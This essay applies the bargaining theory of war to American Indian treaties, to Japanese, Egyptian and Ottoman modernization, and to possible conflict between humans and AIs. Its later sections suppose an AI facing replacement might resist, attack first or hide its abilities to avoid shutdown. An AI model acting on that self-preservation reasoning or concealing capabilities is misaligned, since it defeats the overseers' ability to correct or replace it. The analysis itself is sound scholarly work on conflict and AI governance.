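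Missing information is a poor explanation for wars between sides that understand each other well. Powell points out that Britain became more willing to fight during 1939 because it grew surer of Hitler's aims.

### When the declining side fights now

A commitment problem arises when both sides would prefer some bargain to war, but one of them can't bind itself to keep the bargain. A common cause is shifting power, which means that each side's chance of winning changes over time.

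Let A be the side getting weaker. Its chance of winning a war is p in the present round and will be p − s in every later round, so s is the strength it will lose. A war now would settle the division for good. A puts a total weight of d, between 0 and 1, on all the later rounds and 1 − d on the present one.

If A fights now, it can expect p − a. If it waits, the most it can get in the present round is the whole prize, which is worth 1. After the shift, B could get 1 − (p − s) − b by fighting and won't accept less, so A can get at most p − s + b. A therefore fights now when

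**p − a > (1 − d) + d(p − s + b)**

With p = 0.7, a = b = 0.1 and d = 0.9, the result depends on how much strength A is about to lose:

| A's coming loss of strength, s | Value of fighting now | Most that waiting can bring | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.73 | Peace is possible |
| About 0.24 | 0.6 | About 0.6 | Break-even |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.37 | War |

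When s is 0.5, B would promise A a share of 0.6 forever to avoid an attack, which would leave B with 0.4. But B will soon be able to get 0.7 by fighting, so it would break the promise, and A knows this. If both sides care almost entirely about the future, so that d is close to 1, the condition reduces to s > a + b. The declining side then fights if it is about to lose more strength than a war would waste.

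War can break out even when the declining side, A, loses only a little strength (s = 0.1). In Powell's model A makes the offers, so it gets the most that its rival will concede. In Fearon's model the rising side makes the demands, and after the shift it leaves A only what A could get by fighting, p − s − a. Waiting is then worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55 to A, less than the 0.6 it expects from fighting now, so A attacks.

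Fearon stresses that the declining side fights because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. This can happen even if the declining side doesn't expect an attack and nobody is mistaken or full of hatred.

A side can also be too weak to gain from attacking early. With these costs and this value of d, a side whose chance of winning is below 0.29 gains nothing by attacking now, however fast it is declining, as long as its rival offers as much as it credibly can. Preventive wars, in which a declining side attacks to avoid a worse position later, should therefore start while that side is still fairly strong.

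Powell shows that an advantage to striking first causes war in much the same way, because a side that holds back gives its rival the chance to attack. Suppose A's chance of winning is 0.85 if A attacks first and 0.55 if B does, and each side would lose the equivalent of 0.10 of the disputed prize by fighting. A will attack unless it gets at least 0.75 of the prize, and B will attack unless A gets 0.65 or less, so no division satisfies both. Fearon doubts that this often causes wars by itself, since even the leaders of 1914, who thought striking first mattered a great deal, had lived in peace with the same weapons for years.

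Some concessions themselves change the balance of power. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few small islands, partly because it thought Stalin would use them to demand more. In later work that Powell discusses, Fearon found that this kind of bargaining doesn't lead to war as long as small concessions cause only small changes in strength. The rising side makes one demand after another, each just modest enough that the other side gives in, so the declining side can lose nearly everything without a war. War requires a concession that suddenly changes each side's chance of winning, such as the loss of a mountain pass. Powell calculates that if a war would destroy a fifth of the prize, that chance must shift by at least 25 percentage points.

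### Bargaining power in American treaties

The history of American treaties looks a lot like that series of demands. In *U.S. Treaty Making with American Indians*, Spirling (2012) ranked these treaties by harshness to learn whether terms changed after 1871, when Congress took away the president's power to make treaties with tribes. The sample included some treaties that the Senate had rejected and, for later years, statutes and executive orders. Spirling used a statistical technique to place the texts on one scale by similarity, then used well-known examples to work out which end was harsh.

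The 1871 reform made little difference compared with the shift in power of the 1820s. Spirling concludes that a weaker party facing overwhelming power gains little from particular institutional arrangements. But the reform only changed which American politicians had a say, and gave the tribes no new way to enforce an agreement. It is therefore a poor test of institutions that would give a weaker party a way to enforce one.

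*The elasticity of force* (Wood 1992), a graduate thesis supervised by Terry Anderson of the raid-or-trade model, examined what the government paid for Indian land. Wood concluded that the government used its superior military strength to lower the price. As in the valley example, this could happen without a battle. But hunger and debt would also make a tribe accept less, and their effect is hard to separate from that of military weakness because settlement caused all three.

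The government also repeatedly sought more land. Between 1783 and 1900, the land in some present-day counties went through as many as five separate transfers. The Great Sioux Reservation in the Dakotas shrank after prospectors found minerals there. Selling some land weakened a tribe's bargaining power and made the rest harder to keep, because the sale brought settlers closer. From 1790 to 1871, even a thin settler population in a neighbouring county made a tribe more likely to give up land within the decade.

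American officials sometimes could not have kept their promises to tribes even if they had wanted to. In the 1780s the army evicted settlers from land that treaties had guaranteed to tribes, but more settlers came. In the 1850s Senator John Weller defended the rejection of California's treaties by arguing that the whole army couldn't keep miners off the reservations once digging there became profitable. A tribe that signed a treaty therefore risked both that the government would change its mind and that settlers, who had never agreed to the treaty, would ignore it.

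### Virginia in 1622 and Tecumseh's confederacy

If native leaders could see their position getting worse, we would expect some to have attacked early. The best-known possible example is the 1622 attack on Virginia. The English colonists had been at peace since 1614 with the Powhatans, an alliance of Algonquian-speaking peoples. From 1618 the company that ran the colony offered land to people who came or paid for others to come, and several thousand arrived within four years. Most soon died, but tobacco farms spread along the rivers onto Powhatan land. On 22 March 1622 the Powhatan leader Opechancanough launched a surprise attack that killed 347 colonists, more than a quarter of the total.

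The timing fits the theory well. There were about 1,200 colonists in 1622, and at least 8,000 when Opechancanough attacked again in 1644. The second attack killed several hundred people but did not threaten the colony's survival. The English captured Opechancanough, and a guard shot him dead.

But he may have had other motives in 1622. The English were trying to convert Powhatan children to Christianity, and they had killed a prominent warrior shortly before the attack. Opechancanough also did not follow up his initial success, which is odd if he wanted to destroy the colony before it grew. Some historians think he meant to confine the English to a small area.

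The war ended with a treaty in 1632, although the English were still growing stronger. Fearon, in *Fighting rather than Bargaining*, sees such endings as a general problem for this kind of explanation. If sides fight for years because they can't trust each other to keep a bargain, it's hard to see why so many long wars end in one.

Tecumseh, a Shawnee leader, faced a faster shift in power. Ohio's settler population grew from about 45,000 in 1800 to 231,000 in 1810. In 1809 William Henry Harrison, the governor to whom Jefferson had written about leading Indians into debt, bought roughly 3 million acres from several tribes. Tecumseh replied that the land belonged to all the native nations in common, so no tribe could sell it alone. He built a confederacy to stop further sales, joined the British in their war against the United States in 1812, and died in battle the next year.

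Tecumseh's confederacy is an imperfect example of a declining side starting a preventive war, because Harrison moved first. In November 1811, while Tecumseh was in the South looking for allies, Harrison marched on the confederacy's main town. Its warriors attacked his camp before dawn, but his army drove them off and burned the town. The United States was gaining strength in the long run, which gave the confederacy a reason to fight early. But the confederacy was also growing, and Harrison had a reason to act before Tecumseh found allies who would have made it much harder to beat.

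Many other declining nations never launched such a war. The theory can account for this, since their decline may have been slow or their chances already poor. But nobody recorded p or s, so one can make the theory fit almost any outcome afterwards. The evidence that terms followed power is much better than the evidence that declining nations attacked because they foresaw worse terms.

### Humans and AIs as declining sides

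In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies this theory to AIs that have roughly human-level power, can reason strategically, and have goals that conflict with human goals. The paper leaves out much stronger systems, because they wouldn't have to worry about their losses in a war with humans.

Goldstein expects both sides to have trouble estimating who would win. Nobody knows how to convert a score on an AI test into a chance of military victory, and there are no earlier wars between humans and AIs to learn from. Developers can't easily read an AI's plans from its inner workings. Some people may refuse to believe that software could be a real opponent, and so feel certain that humans would win. Either side might also bluff, which works better when the truth is hard to check.

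The commitment problem would remain even if these estimates were perfect. AI abilities improve with more data and computing power, sometimes in jumps, and AIs increasingly help to build their successors. If humans had a 70% chance of winning now and expected it to fall to 20%, they would be in the position of side A in the example that ends in war. Even if the AIs sincerely preferred a generous settlement to an immediate fight, humans would still have to ask why the AIs would honour it once they were stronger.

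Humans might not need a war to prevent the shift. Goldstein mentions Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which targeted the source of a rival's future strength instead of its army. Humans could refuse to train a more powerful AI, or shut down the computers it runs on. They would lose much less by acting early in these ways than by fighting a war, so a in the condition would be smaller. But an AI that expected such action would have a reason to hide its abilities or move first.

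But humans don't decide as one party. A company that expects large profits from a stronger AI bears only a small part of the risk, so humanity might fail to act early even when it would gain by doing so. The theory treats each side as a single decision-maker, so it can't show which mistake is more likely.

An AI may be the declining side too, because its developers will probably replace it. Suppose it has a 30% chance of winning today and will have none after its replacement, and that *a* is 0.1 and *d* is 0.9. Fighting is worth 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. Waiting is worth at most 0.1, even if humans give it everything it wants until it is replaced, because afterwards it can't hurt them and they will have no need to offer it anything. An AI might therefore attack even when it would probably lose.

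This assumes that the AI cares what happens to its goals after it is gone, and that its successor doesn't share them. If the successor had similar goals, the AI would have much less reason to fight. The weaker AI and the humans may also share an interest in slowing the next model, since both would lose bargaining power to it.

### A prisoner's dilemma and its proposed cure

Replacement is also where the trouble starts for Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. A company whose AI shares 40% of its goals will want to replace it with one that shares 80%. The AI can pursue its own goals better if it resists, and its resistance gives humans a stronger reason to shut it down. Some invented payoffs, with the humans' listed first, show the resulting prisoner's dilemma:

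| | AI keeps the peace | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans keep the peace** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Humans attack** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each side gets more by attacking, so both end up with 1 instead of 3.

Threatening to punish the AI does little good, because it already expects humans to shut it down. Promising it a right not to be shut down doesn't help either, according to Salib and Goldstein, because humans can't credibly promise to honour that right as AIs become more capable. The right would also help the AI only by hurting humans about as much. A contract not to destroy each other wouldn't work either, because if one side broke it, the other would no longer exist to sue.

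Fearon makes a similar point about two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. People who deal with each other repeatedly can often cooperate because each can punish the other's cheating later, but a gunslinger can't punish the other for killing him.

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs contract and property rights, along with a right to sue for harm. These rights would instead let humans and AIs make billions of small deals, each of which a court could enforce. For example, humans might trade computing power for a cure for a cancer. If such trade raises the value of peace to each side from 3 to 6, peace is worth more than a surprise attack, which is worth 5.

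Trade improves the odds of peace in this example but doesn't guarantee it. A side that expects to be attacked still does better by attacking, since it gets 1 instead of 0. Peace therefore requires each side to believe that the other will keep it. The gains from trade must also last. If the AI's gain later falls from 3 to 1, peace is worth only 4 to it and it does better by attacking. Humans who foresee this have a reason to act while they are still strong. Salib and Goldstein think human work will stay valuable to AIs for longer than many people expect, partly because of comparative advantage, though comparative advantage alone doesn't guarantee it.

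They concede that catastrophic conflict could still start in many ways even with these rights, so they also consider placing legal duties on AIs. Their example of trading computing power for a cure suggests how the rights could make things worse. Computing power makes an AI stronger, so an AI that receives it in trade may gain strength with each deal. Trade makes peace more valuable, but it can also speed up the shift in power that makes peace hard to keep. This danger is greatest if AIs can quickly turn their earnings into military or political power while needing less and less from humans. Limiting how much computing power an AI could buy would reduce the danger, but it would also reduce what the AI gains from trade.

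### What could make promises credible

Fearon notes that a rising side can gain by limiting its own growth in strength, because this may prevent an attack. In European diplomacy, states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make similar gains, which reduced the rivals' reasons to go to war. An AI that expected humans to shut it down might likewise accept restrictions on its growth. Humans would need a way to check that the AI was keeping to the restrictions, and the AI would need some assurance that humans would not use the extra time to destroy it.

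Goldstein thinks it would be hard to compromise on an AI's right to improve itself or on an off-switch, because any compromise would itself shift power. Given Fearon's result on gradual concessions, this seems too pessimistic about self-improvement, since humans and AIs could agree on a small improvement, see what it did, and then bargain about the next. An off-switch is harder because accepting or removing one could shift power in a single step.

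Goldstein also proposes capping increases in AI capabilities. Even slowing them could help. Suppose side A still loses 0.5 of its chance of winning, but in ten equal steps, one per round, instead of all at once. At each step B is still weak enough to accept a small share, so A can collect a large part of the prize while it is still strong. The most A can get by waiting rises from 0.37 to about 0.73, which is more than the 0.6 it gets by fighting, so peace becomes possible. If B drives the hardest bargain it can, as in Fearon's model, the steps have to be slightly smaller.

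Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has a different reason for slowing down. In September, he called for slower gains in AI capabilities so that work on preventing the risks could keep up (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). In November, he outlined legislation that includes speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AIs build better AIs that then build still better ones (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). He opposes a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Anthropic has also delayed some of its own training, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

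Such a speed limit would address the commitment problem, though Amodei doesn't argue for it in those terms. Recursive self-improvement is the most obvious way for the balance of power to change faster than anyone could renegotiate. The plan would also place outside evaluators inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's, which could help humans judge how strong an AI is.

But a speed limit is also a promise, and a company or country that secretly broke it could gain a large lead over those that obeyed. If the others expected this, they would have less reason to obey. Amodei's September plan therefore included coordination with China on safety, while keeping American export controls. Voluntary delays by one company are easier to arrange, but they slow the overall shift only if its rivals don't use the time to overtake it.

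Monitoring also has to take few enough resources to be worth continuing. Powell describes a cause of war that requires no shift in power, in which a side fights because permanent deterrence would take too many resources. Suppose humans keep 0.7 of the prize but use 0.15 every round to watch and deter AIs. Peace is then worth 0.55 to them, less than the 0.6 they could expect from a war. Better tools for monitoring AIs could therefore make peace more stable even if they did not slow AI progress.

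Slowing the shift doesn't change where it ends. In the ten-step example, A would avoid a war and do well for a while, but its share after the last step is at most 0.3, the same as if it had lost its strength all at once. The extra time helps humans in the long run only if they use it to change something else, such as whether AIs want what people want. Amodei believes that AI can be built safely, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei mostly asserts rather than argues that things will go well if everyone does their job.

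The prospect of replacement would remain a problem however fast power shifted. Developers could promise to store an old model instead of deleting it, or to spend some money on its goals after retiring it. That might be enough for an AI with a small chance of winning a fight. But the AI would have to trust people it could no longer punish, much as a tribe had to trust the government after signing away the land that gave the tribe its bargaining power.

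## Whether the weaker side can catch up: Japan, Egypt and the Ottoman Empire

A weaker party that can't trust a stronger one's promises can try to become strong enough not to need them. Historians call it defensive modernization when a threatened state adopts a stronger rival's weapons, industry and institutions to stay independent. Many governments tried it in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Pseudoerasmus' *State Capacity & the Sino-Japanese Divergence* (2014), a blog essay, mentions reformers in the Ottoman Empire, Egypt, Iran and China, and concludes that only Japan drastically changed its institutions, imported Western technology and achieved sustained growth.

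### A race with a deadline

A ruler who wants a modern army needs guns, ships and foreign instructors, and must pay for them long before new factories bring in any revenue. Raising taxes usually means taking power from the local lords and tax collectors who kept much of the old revenue, and they resist. Foreign loans postpone that fight, but creditors may take over part of the treasury if the ruler can't repay them. The stronger rival can also see the new army growing and may attack before that army is ready, as the theory of preventive war predicts.

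The weaker side can win this race without becoming an equal. In the inequality R − C > T, it only has to raise C, the cost of conquest, until the stronger side prefers to trade. Suppose the rival is G times as strong today, and the modernizer would be safe with a fraction f of the rival's strength. If the modernizer's strength grows at a rate of h a year and the rival's at g, both compounding continuously, then

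**years needed = ln(fG) ÷ (h − g)**

Suppose a state has a tenth of its rival's strength and would be safe with half. If it grows at 10% a year and the rival at 2%, it needs about 20 years to reach that point. If the rival grows at 8%, it needs about 80, and if the rival grows faster than it does, it never reaches half. So whether a modernizer can become safe depends heavily on how fast its rival is still improving, which it usually can't control.

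### Japan

In July 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the United States Navy sailed into the bay of Edo, now Tokyo, with four warships and demanded that Japan open its ports. Japan had no national army or treasury to back a refusal. The shogun, its hereditary military ruler, directly governed about 15% of the country, and some 260 lords ran the rest with their own taxes and soldiers. Between 1854 and 1866 the shogun's government accepted unequal treaties that opened ports, exempted foreigners from Japanese courts and limited most import duties to about 5%.

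Two domains in the south-west, Satsuma and Choshu, attacked foreigners in the early 1860s, and Western ships bombarded both. In 1868 they and their allies overthrew the shogun in the name of the Meiji emperor. They had campaigned against foreign influence, but once in power they began copying the West. They abolished the domains in 1871 and soon introduced compulsory schooling, conscription and a uniform land tax. Peasants revolted against all three. The samurai, the old warrior class, revolted over losing their stipends and their right to carry swords. The new army put down the last large rising in 1877.

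The land tax paid for much of what followed. *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution* (Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein, 2025) reports that government spending tripled in real terms between 1871 and 1874, and that by 1884 Japan collected eight times as much tax per person as China. The government hired about 2,400 foreign instructors and advisers. One official had earlier advised getting an instructor, or "live machine", with each machine bought. The government took only two small foreign loans, in 1870 and 1873, and no more until 1897.

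For a long time the reforms did little for industry. In 1883, about 80% of Japan's exports were still primary products such as raw materials. By 1896, around 60% were manufactures. Juhász and colleagues think the change came when Japanese business owners could read in Japanese how to make things. In 1870, 84% of the world's technical books were in English, French, German or Italian. Japanese lacked words for much of the new technology, so government translators built them from Chinese characters, for example combining "electric" and "message" to make "telegraph". They published a first English–Japanese dictionary in 1862 and a much larger one in 1871. Japanese libraries hold eight translations of Western technical books made before 1860 and 608 made before 1900. At least 74% of the translators between 1870 and 1885 worked for the government, probably because a private publisher couldn't stop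 others from paraphrasing a translation it had paid for.

One cotton mill shows the problem that the dictionaries solved. The lord of Satsuma had an English book on spinning but nobody who could translate it into Japanese. He sent it to Nagasaki to be translated into Dutch, which his adviser could read. The translation into Dutch alone took a year. The mill opened in 1867, eleven years after the lord had hired the adviser.

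To test their explanation, Juhász and colleagues compared the wording of technical manuals for each industry with the wording of British patents from 1780 to 1852. A close match suggests that the industry had a lot to gain from British technology. In Japan, exports grew 12 percentage points faster each year in industries whose match was one standard deviation closer. The pattern appeared only after 1890, once the books existed, and on average it did not appear in countries without such books. This is better evidence than the timing alone, because a general improvement such as safer property should have helped charcoal makers as well as spinners. But Japan's first engineering graduates were reaching the factories in the same years and would have helped the same industries most, so their effect is hard to separate from that of the books.

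By the 1890s foreign governments were treating Japan differently. In July 1894 Britain agreed to give up its separate courts in Japan from 1899, and Japan regained full control of its tariffs in 1911. It defeated China in 1895 and Russia in 1905. To fight Russia it borrowed about £82 million abroad, far more than in the dangerous early years, and it bought its battleships from British yards.

Catching up secured Japan's independence, but it also made Japan a stronger power for its neighbours to fear. In 1876, only 22 years after its own first unequal treaty, Japan used warships to impose one on Korea. It took Taiwan from China in 1895 and killed thousands of people who resisted. It made Korea a protectorate in 1905 and annexed it in 1910.

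### Egypt

Muhammad Ali, an Ottoman officer who became governor of Egypt in 1805, started half a century earlier than the Japanese. He replaced the contractors who had collected taxes for profit with officials who collected a land tax for him. In the early 1820s he began conscripting peasants, and by the 1830s his army had well over 100,000 men. Some peasants blinded themselves in one eye or cut off a finger to avoid serving.

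Panza and Williamson (2013) explain in *Did Muhammad Ali Foster Industrialization in Early 19th Century Egypt?* that state monopolies supplied much of the money. The government bought crops from farmers at a low price and sold them abroad at a much higher one. If it paid 6 for a bale of cotton worth 10 on the world market, it would earn 4 on every bale it exported. A state mill that received the bale for 6 would pay 4 less than a foreign mill buying at the full price. The government also shut private urban workshops, forced craftsmen into its own factories, and punished people whose cloth did not carry an official stamp.

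By 1834 Egypt had as many cotton spindles per person as Spain, and the two countries tied for fifth in the world. According to *Egypt's Forgotten Industrial Revolution*, an online essay, Egypt had about thirty cotton mills, and local craftsmen built much of the machinery. One English visitor thought the mills wasted half their cotton, and most used no steam engines. Panza and Williamson reply that both choices made sense in a country where cotton and labour were cheap and fuel was expensive. They conclude that Muhammad Ali's policies promoted industry at a time when it was shrinking in other poor countries because the prices of exported commodities were rising relative to those of manufactured goods. They don't ask whether the policies were worth the harm to Egyptians, whose real wages fell.

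Foreign powers attacked this system first by treaty and then by force. In 1838 Britain and the Ottoman sultan, who was still formally Muhammad Ali's overlord, signed a commercial convention that banned monopolies throughout the empire. British merchants could now buy directly from farmers and export the goods after paying a 12% duty. In the cotton example, a merchant could offer a farmer almost 8.8 for a bale, so the state could no longer get it for 6. The state would lose most of its profit on exports and most of the hidden subsidy to its mills. The 3% import duty mattered less, because duties had long been about that low and Muhammad Ali had other ways of keeping foreign cloth out.

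The Anglo-Ottoman trade convention of 1838 had little effect in Egypt while nobody could make its governor, Muhammad Ali, obey it. In June 1839 his army destroyed the sultan's at Nezib, near the present border between Turkey and Syria, and the Ottoman fleet then defected to him. Britain, Austria, Prussia and Russia intervened. In July 1840 they offered to let his family keep Egypt permanently, and to let him govern southern Syria for life, if he accepted within ten days. He refused. British and Austrian ships helped drive his army out of Syria that autumn, and a British squadron appeared off Alexandria. Under the settlement of 1841 his family kept Egypt, but he had to limit his army to 18,000 men and accept the empire's treaties, including the convention.

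That cap probably harmed the factories as much as the ban on monopolies did, since the army had been their best customer. Panza and Williamson note that Muhammad Ali softened his policies in the 1840s partly because of hunger and discontent at home. By the time he died in 1849, most of the factories had closed or were in decay. His successors opened Egypt to trade and borrowed heavily abroad. They defaulted in 1876, and Britain occupied the country in 1882.

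### The Ottoman Empire

The sultan's own reforms, known as the Tanzimat or "reorganization", began in November 1839, months after the defeat at Nezib. The new sultan, Abdülmecid, issued a decree promising his subjects security of life and property, regular taxes and fairer conscription. A second decree in 1856 promised equal treatment to non-Muslims. Over the following decades his government and its successors founded new schools, courts and ministries.

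The Ottoman government was much less successful at collecting taxes. In 1840 it replaced private tax collectors with salaried officials, as Muhammad Ali had done in Egypt, but revenue fell and it brought the private collectors back within about two years. In 1854 it took its first foreign loan because it could not cover the cost of the Crimean War against Russia. It borrowed again almost every year until 1874, and spent much of the money on the army, the navy, palaces and payments on earlier loans.

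The loans cost more than their stated interest rates. A government that signs for £100 at 6% interest but receives only £60 from the bankers pays 10% on the money it gets. By 1875 the Ottomans owed about £200 million, and the annual payments would have taken more than half of the state's revenue. That October they announced they could pay only half the interest in cash, and the next year they stopped paying altogether.

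In 1881 the Ottoman government agreed to let the Public Debt Administration, an organisation run mainly by foreign bondholders, collect several of its taxes, including those on salt, spirits and silk. In exchange, the creditors wrote off close to half of the debt. The Administration employed thousands of people across the empire and collected taxes efficiently, so lenders offered the government lower interest rates. But the government could no longer decide how to spend one of its most reliable sources of income.

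The empire survived for another four decades, partly because European powers competed over who would take its territory. It lost most of its Balkan lands, but its reformed army defeated a British-led invasion at Gallipoli in 1915–16. After the empire's defeat in 1918, officers trained in its schools built the army that kept Turkey independent. In 1923 the Allies gave up foreigners' exemption from Turkish courts. A state that modernizes without catching up can therefore still make conquest difficult enough to keep a core of its territory.

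### Why Japan did better

| | Japan | Egypt | Ottoman Empire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for reform before the main test | 26 years, from 1868 to war with China in 1894 | About 28 years, from the first monopolies in 1812 to 1840 | 36 years, from 1839 to the default of 1875 |
| Foreign debt in that time | Two small loans | Little | About £200 million |
| Terms of trade treaties | Import duties of about 5% | Low import duties and, from 1838, a ban on monopolies | The same convention as Egypt |
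| Tax collection | National land tax | Land tax and monopolies | Private collectors soon returned |
| Internal unity | Revolts ended by 1877 | Obedience by force | Repeated revolts by provinces and nationalities |
| Distance from the main European powers | Months by sea | Within reach of the Mediterranean fleets | On their borders |
| Result | Equal treaties and an empire | Army capped in 1841, occupation in 1882 | Creditor control, heavy losses, survival until 1922 |

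Time alone can't explain these results, because Egypt had slightly longer than Japan. Tariffs can't either, because Japan industrialized under duties almost as low as the Ottomans'. Debt explains much of what happened to the Ottomans and to Muhammad Ali's successors, but Muhammad Ali himself lost to warships.

Egypt and Japan both centralized quickly, and both then attacked a large neighbouring empire. Muhammad Ali threatened to break up the Ottoman Empire, which four nearby powers wanted to preserve, and he rejected their compromise. Japan faced a similar demand in 1895, when Russia, Germany and France told it to return some of the territory it had just taken from China. It complied, kept Taiwan and a huge indemnity, and spent the next nine years preparing to fight Russia. Knowing when to back down may have mattered as much as building factories. Japan was also helped by its distance from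 stronger powers. Perry's voyage there from Virginia took more than seven months, whereas the British navy had a base much closer to Egypt, at Malta.

Japan's translations may also have given it an advantage. Juhász and colleagues found only 71 technical books in Arabic by 1870. That count probably understates Egypt's efforts, because it leaves out medicine and pure science, and Muhammad Ali had opened a school for translators in 1835. Still, his factories relied on orders from above, and few Egyptians outside them could have learned enough from books to start their own.

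A review of the economic historian Peer Vries's book *Averting a Great Divergence* criticizes the book for emphasizing the Japanese state's wish to develop, since individual policymakers across Asia wanted the same thing. In *Geopolitics and Asia's little divergence*, Koyama, Moriguchi and Sng (2018) suggest that a country's size affected what its reformers could do. In their model, a country is a line, enemies threaten one or both ends, and a government's power weakens with distance from its base.

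In a simplified version, both ends of a country of length L face a threat of strength D, and a government loses b units of strength for every unit of distance. A single government in the middle needs a strength of D + bL/2 to hold both ends. Two regional governments, each based at its own frontier, need only D each. If the cost of strength rises with its square, the comparison is between

**(D + bL/2)² and 2D²**

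With D = 10 and b = 1, a short country with L = 4 bears a burden of 144 under one government and 200 under two, so its leaders gain by centralizing. The reverse holds for a long country with L = 20, where the burden is 400 under one government and 200 under two. Before 1840, China's main threat came from the northern steppe, and one strong government near that frontier was enough. Once European navies arrived in the south while Russia pressed from the north, China's rulers had a reason to hand power to the provinces, which made national reform harder.

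The model fits China and Japan well, and it suggests why the Ottomans struggled, since they had enemies on several sides and a large territory. It can't explain Egypt, which was compact and centralized. The cases are too few and too different to show how much each cause contributed. They do show that catching up was possible but rare, and even Japan, the one success, took about forty years from the first warships to equal treatment.

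### A target that moves much faster

Japan had advantages in catching up with its rivals that people may not have with advanced AI. Japanese students could learn anything that British engineers knew, and graduates soon replaced most of the foreign instructors. British firms were also eager to sell, and Japanese mills trained their workers partly with translated catalogues from Platt Brothers, the English company that made their machines. By 1910 Japanese textile mills produced almost as much per unit of capital as British ones.

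Britain's technology was also improving slowly enough for old knowledge to stay useful. Juhász and colleagues predicted Japan's growth after 1880 from patents that were at least 28 years old by then. They cite an estimate that countries adopted new technologies an average of 45 years after their invention. A student could spend five years mastering a British textbook and still use it to build a competitive mill.

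AI is improving on a very different timescale. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures their "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that the horizon on METR's largely software-based tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows about tenfold in a year and a thousandfold in three. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

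The doubling time seems reliable. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis to account for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3. At the present rate, an error that large would shift the dates by only about four months.

It is less clear what the trend means outside tests. AI is weaker at work that requires judgment and can't be graded automatically. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections based on METR's work with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally.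 The projected length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time is 33 times the length in OpenAI's data and 41 times the length in Google's.

If real work improved as fast as the test results, a 33-fold gap would mean a delay of only about 18 months. But Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the projections between June and October, which would mean the delay is getting longer. METR's study of how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic is evidence in the other direction. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarizes its central estimate as progress at about twice the earlier rate, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times.

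A tenfold yearly increase in AI's time horizon is not a tenfold increase in power, so the figure can't stand in for military strength in the catching-up formula. But even if AI's practical abilities grew at a small fraction of that rate, they would grow much faster than people can improve their own by study. Unaided learning therefore seems hopeless as a way for people to keep up with AI once it has moved ahead. The more serious proposals involve using AI, changing people, or making better use of what people already own.

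### Using AI to keep up with AI

People can use AI, much as the Japanese used British machines. A government with good AI advisers and AI-run defences grows stronger whenever the models improve, without its people having to spend years studying the technology first. AI can also translate and explain a manual in seconds, which removes the obstacle that held up the Satsuma mill. If humans had AIs that reliably did what they asked, they would not have to catch up with AI.

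This assumes that the AI is reliable, but the fear of a stronger AI party begins with misaligned AIs. Japanese crews controlled the British-built battleships in their navy. Foreign instructors had loyalties of their own, but there were only about 2,400 of them, they worked under Japanese officials, and Japanese engineers could eventually check their work. People who hand their defence to an AI they can't check rely on it as both the machine and the instructor, without the ability to check its work that Japan eventually had.

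People could rely on older or weaker models that they have had time to test. At METR's rate, a model a year behind the best would have a time horizon a tenth as long. Defenders might accept that handicap if they had far more hardware, or if catching misbehaviour were much easier than hiding it. The handicap would be smaller if AI improved more slowly, so people who want to rely on trusted AI have another reason to favour a slower pace.

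### Upgrading people

Assadi suggests that people could be upgraded as AIs are, which might mean drugs, brain implants, genetic changes or, most radically, a digital copy of a person's brain. In the AXRP interview, Filan doubts this, partly because of how brains are structured. Engineers can record everything that went into an AI, inspect all its artificial neurons, and design it from the start to be easy to improve. Brains didn't evolve to be easy to improve, and a digital copy of one would be just as messy as the original.

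Assadi answers that people would have a lot of wealth at risk, so upgrades could be worth buying even if they cost much more than upgrades for AIs. Filan gives the example that being able to run accurate simulations of somebody else might matter. Assadi agrees that this could help someone find out whether a potential business partner would cheat, and thinks digital copies of people could do it too.

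That seems reasonable as long as the price is high but finite, and the technology arrives in time. The second condition is more doubtful. Children born next year with improved genes would not grow up until the mid-2040s. Digital copies of people would avoid that wait, but nobody can yet copy a human brain, and AI is already here. Researchers might need very advanced AI to develop the technology, so people would have to get through the dangerous period before they could upgrade.

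Upgrades would also reach some people before others. Japan's neighbours gained nothing when Japan caught up. A small group of enhanced people could likewise become another stronger party, with the same choice between trading with others and taking what others have.

### Owning the machines

Humans start out owning all the data centres, chip factories and power stations that AI needs, an advantage that no nineteenth-century modernizer had. In this respect they are more like Britain than like Japan in 1853. AI is the newcomer, and it has learned largely from human writing, as Japanese engineers learned from British manuals.

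Britain sold Japan warships, made it an ally in 1902, and benefited from the relationship for decades. It could have refused to sell, but French and German yards would have taken the orders. Japan attacked Britain's Asian colonies in December 1941 and captured Singapore two months later. A stronger party that helps a weaker one catch up can benefit for a long time and still lose badly in the end, particularly if competition among suppliers makes it hard to stop helping.

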